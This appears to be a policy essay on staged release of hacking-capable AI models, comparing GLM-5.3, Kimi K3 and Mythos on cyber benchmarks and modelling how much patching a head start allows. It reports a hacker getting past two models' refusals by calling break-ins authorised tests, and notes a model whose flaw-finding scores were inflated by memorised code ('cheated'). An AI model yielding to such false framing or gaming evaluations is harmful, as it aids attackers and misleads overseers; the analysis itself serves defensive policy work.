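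The next open-weight model seemed to justify AISI's caution. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July. On the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, though no one was defending the simulated network. When the testers gave it 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, it never produced an attack that would let an attacker run code of their choice. The best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

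### GLM-5.3

Three weeks later, on August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. Its stated reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments and was giving early access to selected security partners. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) adds that Z.ai said the abilities had developed faster than it expected.

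Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons before. Z.ai also announced a trusted-access programme for the most sensitive functions and a plan to audit open-source projects. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, rather than leaving control of them to a few closed-model companies.

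Z.ai released the weights on August 28, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic had expected others to need 6 to 12 months to reach similar abilities.

The two-week hold gave Z.ai time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, but users can remove many safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Two weeks is also less than half the 30 days that Anthropic's new disclosure rules will give a vendor to fix one severe flaw, so partners who used the model to find flaws were unlikely to see them fixed before the release. The licence does not restrain attackers either. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that it requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service.

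#### How close it came to Mythos

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 did much worse than Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 browser flaws to test how well models turn flaws into working attacks.

| Model | Released | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
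| Mythos 5 | June, to vetted users | 78% | Z.ai |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 54% | Z.ai |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 100% | OpenAI |

The benchmark gives credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without completing an attack. Z.ai reported 24.4% for GLM-5.2, in line with the government testers' figure, which is a reason to trust its figure for GLM-5.3 too. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

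Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months by training the same base model for longer on more varied tasks. This suggests that a shortage of chips may not protect a lead for long. In June, an American executive had told Axios that China lacked the chips and data to build a competitive frontier model, which may still be true of training the largest models from scratch.

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, and in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could, and that its safeguards were weak. They expected it to make malicious hackers significantly more capable, though they noted that defenders could use it too. In the tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks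 in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

That looks much closer than the ExploitBench scores, most likely because Anthropic compared against the April preview, while Z.ai compared against the stronger model from June. If so, an open-weight model in August could do nearly what a restricted one could do in April.

Anthropic had an interest in the finding, since it sells a competing model and had argued that others would soon catch up. But CAISI reached a similar conclusion on September 17. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated it was about four months behind the leading American systems.

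Other estimates of the lag are longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI) combines several benchmarks and places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a slightly different assessment. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular first saw this kind of progress in a closed model from December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months.

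Irregular tested how well models find flaws by planting flaws in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, remembering the original code helped GLM-5.3. Closed models do this too, so it may not change the ranking much, but it makes all the models look better at finding flaws than they would be in unfamiliar software.

Others may reach a restricted capability in four to eight months, which is a wide range for planning a defence. Defenders who need six months should plan on having only four, since finishing early does little harm.

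#### How much of the 143 days defenders could use

Only the first Glasswing partners had the full 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The about 150 organisations that joined on June 2 had 87 days, and the US export order interrupted access to Mythos 5 during that time. Everyone else had to wait for the partners' fixes.

Attackers also faced some delay. KIberblick puts the minimum for running the model at 217 GB, far more than an ordinary home computer can handle. But a criminal can rent a suitable server, and costs tend to fall.

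### Whether restriction is pointless

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that keeping dangerous models from criminals was "an unwinnable battle". Uren wants governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and to put less effort into guardrails and export bans.

Uren's main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker was careless enough to edit a CV on the server used for the attacks. The two models flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions, because the hacker presented the break-ins as authorised tests. Uren thinks an open-weight model that runs on a personal computer could now do the same job.

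The example is strong evidence against relying on a model's refusals, but weaker evidence against vetting, because both models were available to anyone who signed up. Uren says that only a user's intent separates a legitimate test from a crime, and vetting is an imperfect way to learn about that intent.

Restricting Mythos does little about ordinary crime, which does not need the best model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a private AI agent could help with many parts of the trade in stolen access, payment services and hacking tools that criminals already depend on. No provider monitors an agent running on a criminal's own machine.

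The argument for restriction concerns more advanced attacks. Fasano and colleagues say that early access let trusted defenders find flaws before malicious hackers had a comparable model. A developer can repeat this with each new generation of models. Within a week of GLM-5.3's release, OpenAI had launched a model that scored far higher on ExploitBench, and it limited the full hacking functions to a small group. Defenders who use the newer model can then stay a generation ahead of attackers.

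*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that both sides of the debate over staged release can cite GLM-5.3. The open-weight model nearly caught up in under five months, but its developer also thought a delay was worthwhile. Openness also helped defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself after OpenAI's test models broke into its systems in July.

### What would decide the argument

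A head start is useful only if people install fixes before it ends. Suppose that organisations install a fix at a steady rate, so that half of those still exposed do so every *h* days. After a lead time of *L* days, the share protected is:

1 − 2^(−*L*/*h*)

The table uses invented values of *h*, the 143 days of the Mythos case, and the generous assumption that the fix is ready on the first day.

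| Time for half to install the fix | Protected after 143 days | Protected after 173 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 99% | 99.8% |
| 100 days | 63% | 70% |
| 1,000 days | 9% | 11% |

Another month of restriction helps most when defenders work at a moderate speed. Very quick defenders have already finished, and a month makes little difference to very slow ones. Restriction is pointless for software that almost nobody updates, such as the software on old hospital equipment, where money for replacements would do more good than a longer delay.

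Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of those under attack. At that rate, about 84% of the exposed systems would be patched after 143 days. But defenders give priority to flaws on that list, and the figure predates the surge in flaws found by AI. The 55 days are also counted only from when a patch becomes available. Even in early November, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, so most of those flaws had no patch when GLM-5.3 came out.

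Attack reports from autumn 2026 are worrying but inconclusive. In November, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Nippon.com, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is more than seven times the spring's daily rate, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

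The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3. But the British agency said attackers were using both cheap open models and illegally resold access to other models, so open weights may explain only part of the rise. It also said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) had predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws.

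Investigators could learn much more by recording which model the attacker used in each serious breach and when a patch for the flaw became available. If most victims were breached through flaws that had patches before August 28, the head start was long enough and they failed to use it. If most were breached through flaws that had no patch, a longer restriction would probably have helped. Many breaches that began with stolen passwords would support Uren's view, because finding software flaws faster does not prevent such breaches.

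### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, proposed in 2025 that governments plan around "adaptation buffers", the periods between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced AI models and its spread to many other people. A buffer exists because the first developer to reach a given level usually pays far more than those who follow. As the cost falls, the buffer eventually ends, so Toner thinks it is a mistake to try to stop the spread permanently. She would rather use the time to make society more resilient.

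Even without any restriction, a buffer can exist before others reach a capability, as long as they need time to catch up. If the first developer publishes its model's weights, that buffer disappears the same day. Restriction therefore preserves the buffer but can seldom extend it much.

Someone has to notice when a buffer starts in order to use it, as AISI did for hacking with its tests in April. Someone also has to know what needs doing and be able to pay for it. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* proposes that the US government make some defensive tools available as open source, and that Congress fund important non-profit organisations to find and patch flaws. Such funding takes time to approve. With a buffer of four or five months, a legislature that starts debating only after an alarming model appears will probably finish too late, so legislatures should set up the fund in advance.

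### Why biology may be different

An attack using a biological design also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, whereas one using a hacking model takes little more than a computer. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody is known to have caught the disease.

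These barriers can keep a dangerous capability rare for years after the knowledge is public. They also give governments something to control after a model has leaked. A DNA supplier can refuse an order whether the design came from a restricted model or a downloaded one, so a screening rule remains partly effective even after restrictions on the model have stopped working.

Skilled people face much lower barriers than beginners. In 2018 a Canadian team published its reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA it had ordered by post. The work cost about $100,000 and took around six months. The researchers were experts on this family of viruses, so their success is weak evidence of what beginners could do. AI advice and automated laboratories could narrow the gap between experts and beginners.

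Defenders in biology also need more time, because a vaccine takes much longer than a software patch to develop and deliver. A two-year lead could therefore be less useful against a new pathogen than a four-month lead against a software flaw. Some protections, such as better ventilation, mask stockpiles and wastewater monitoring for new diseases, do not depend on knowing the pathogen. Governments can start on these before a dangerous capability appears, and each shortens the lead time they will need later.
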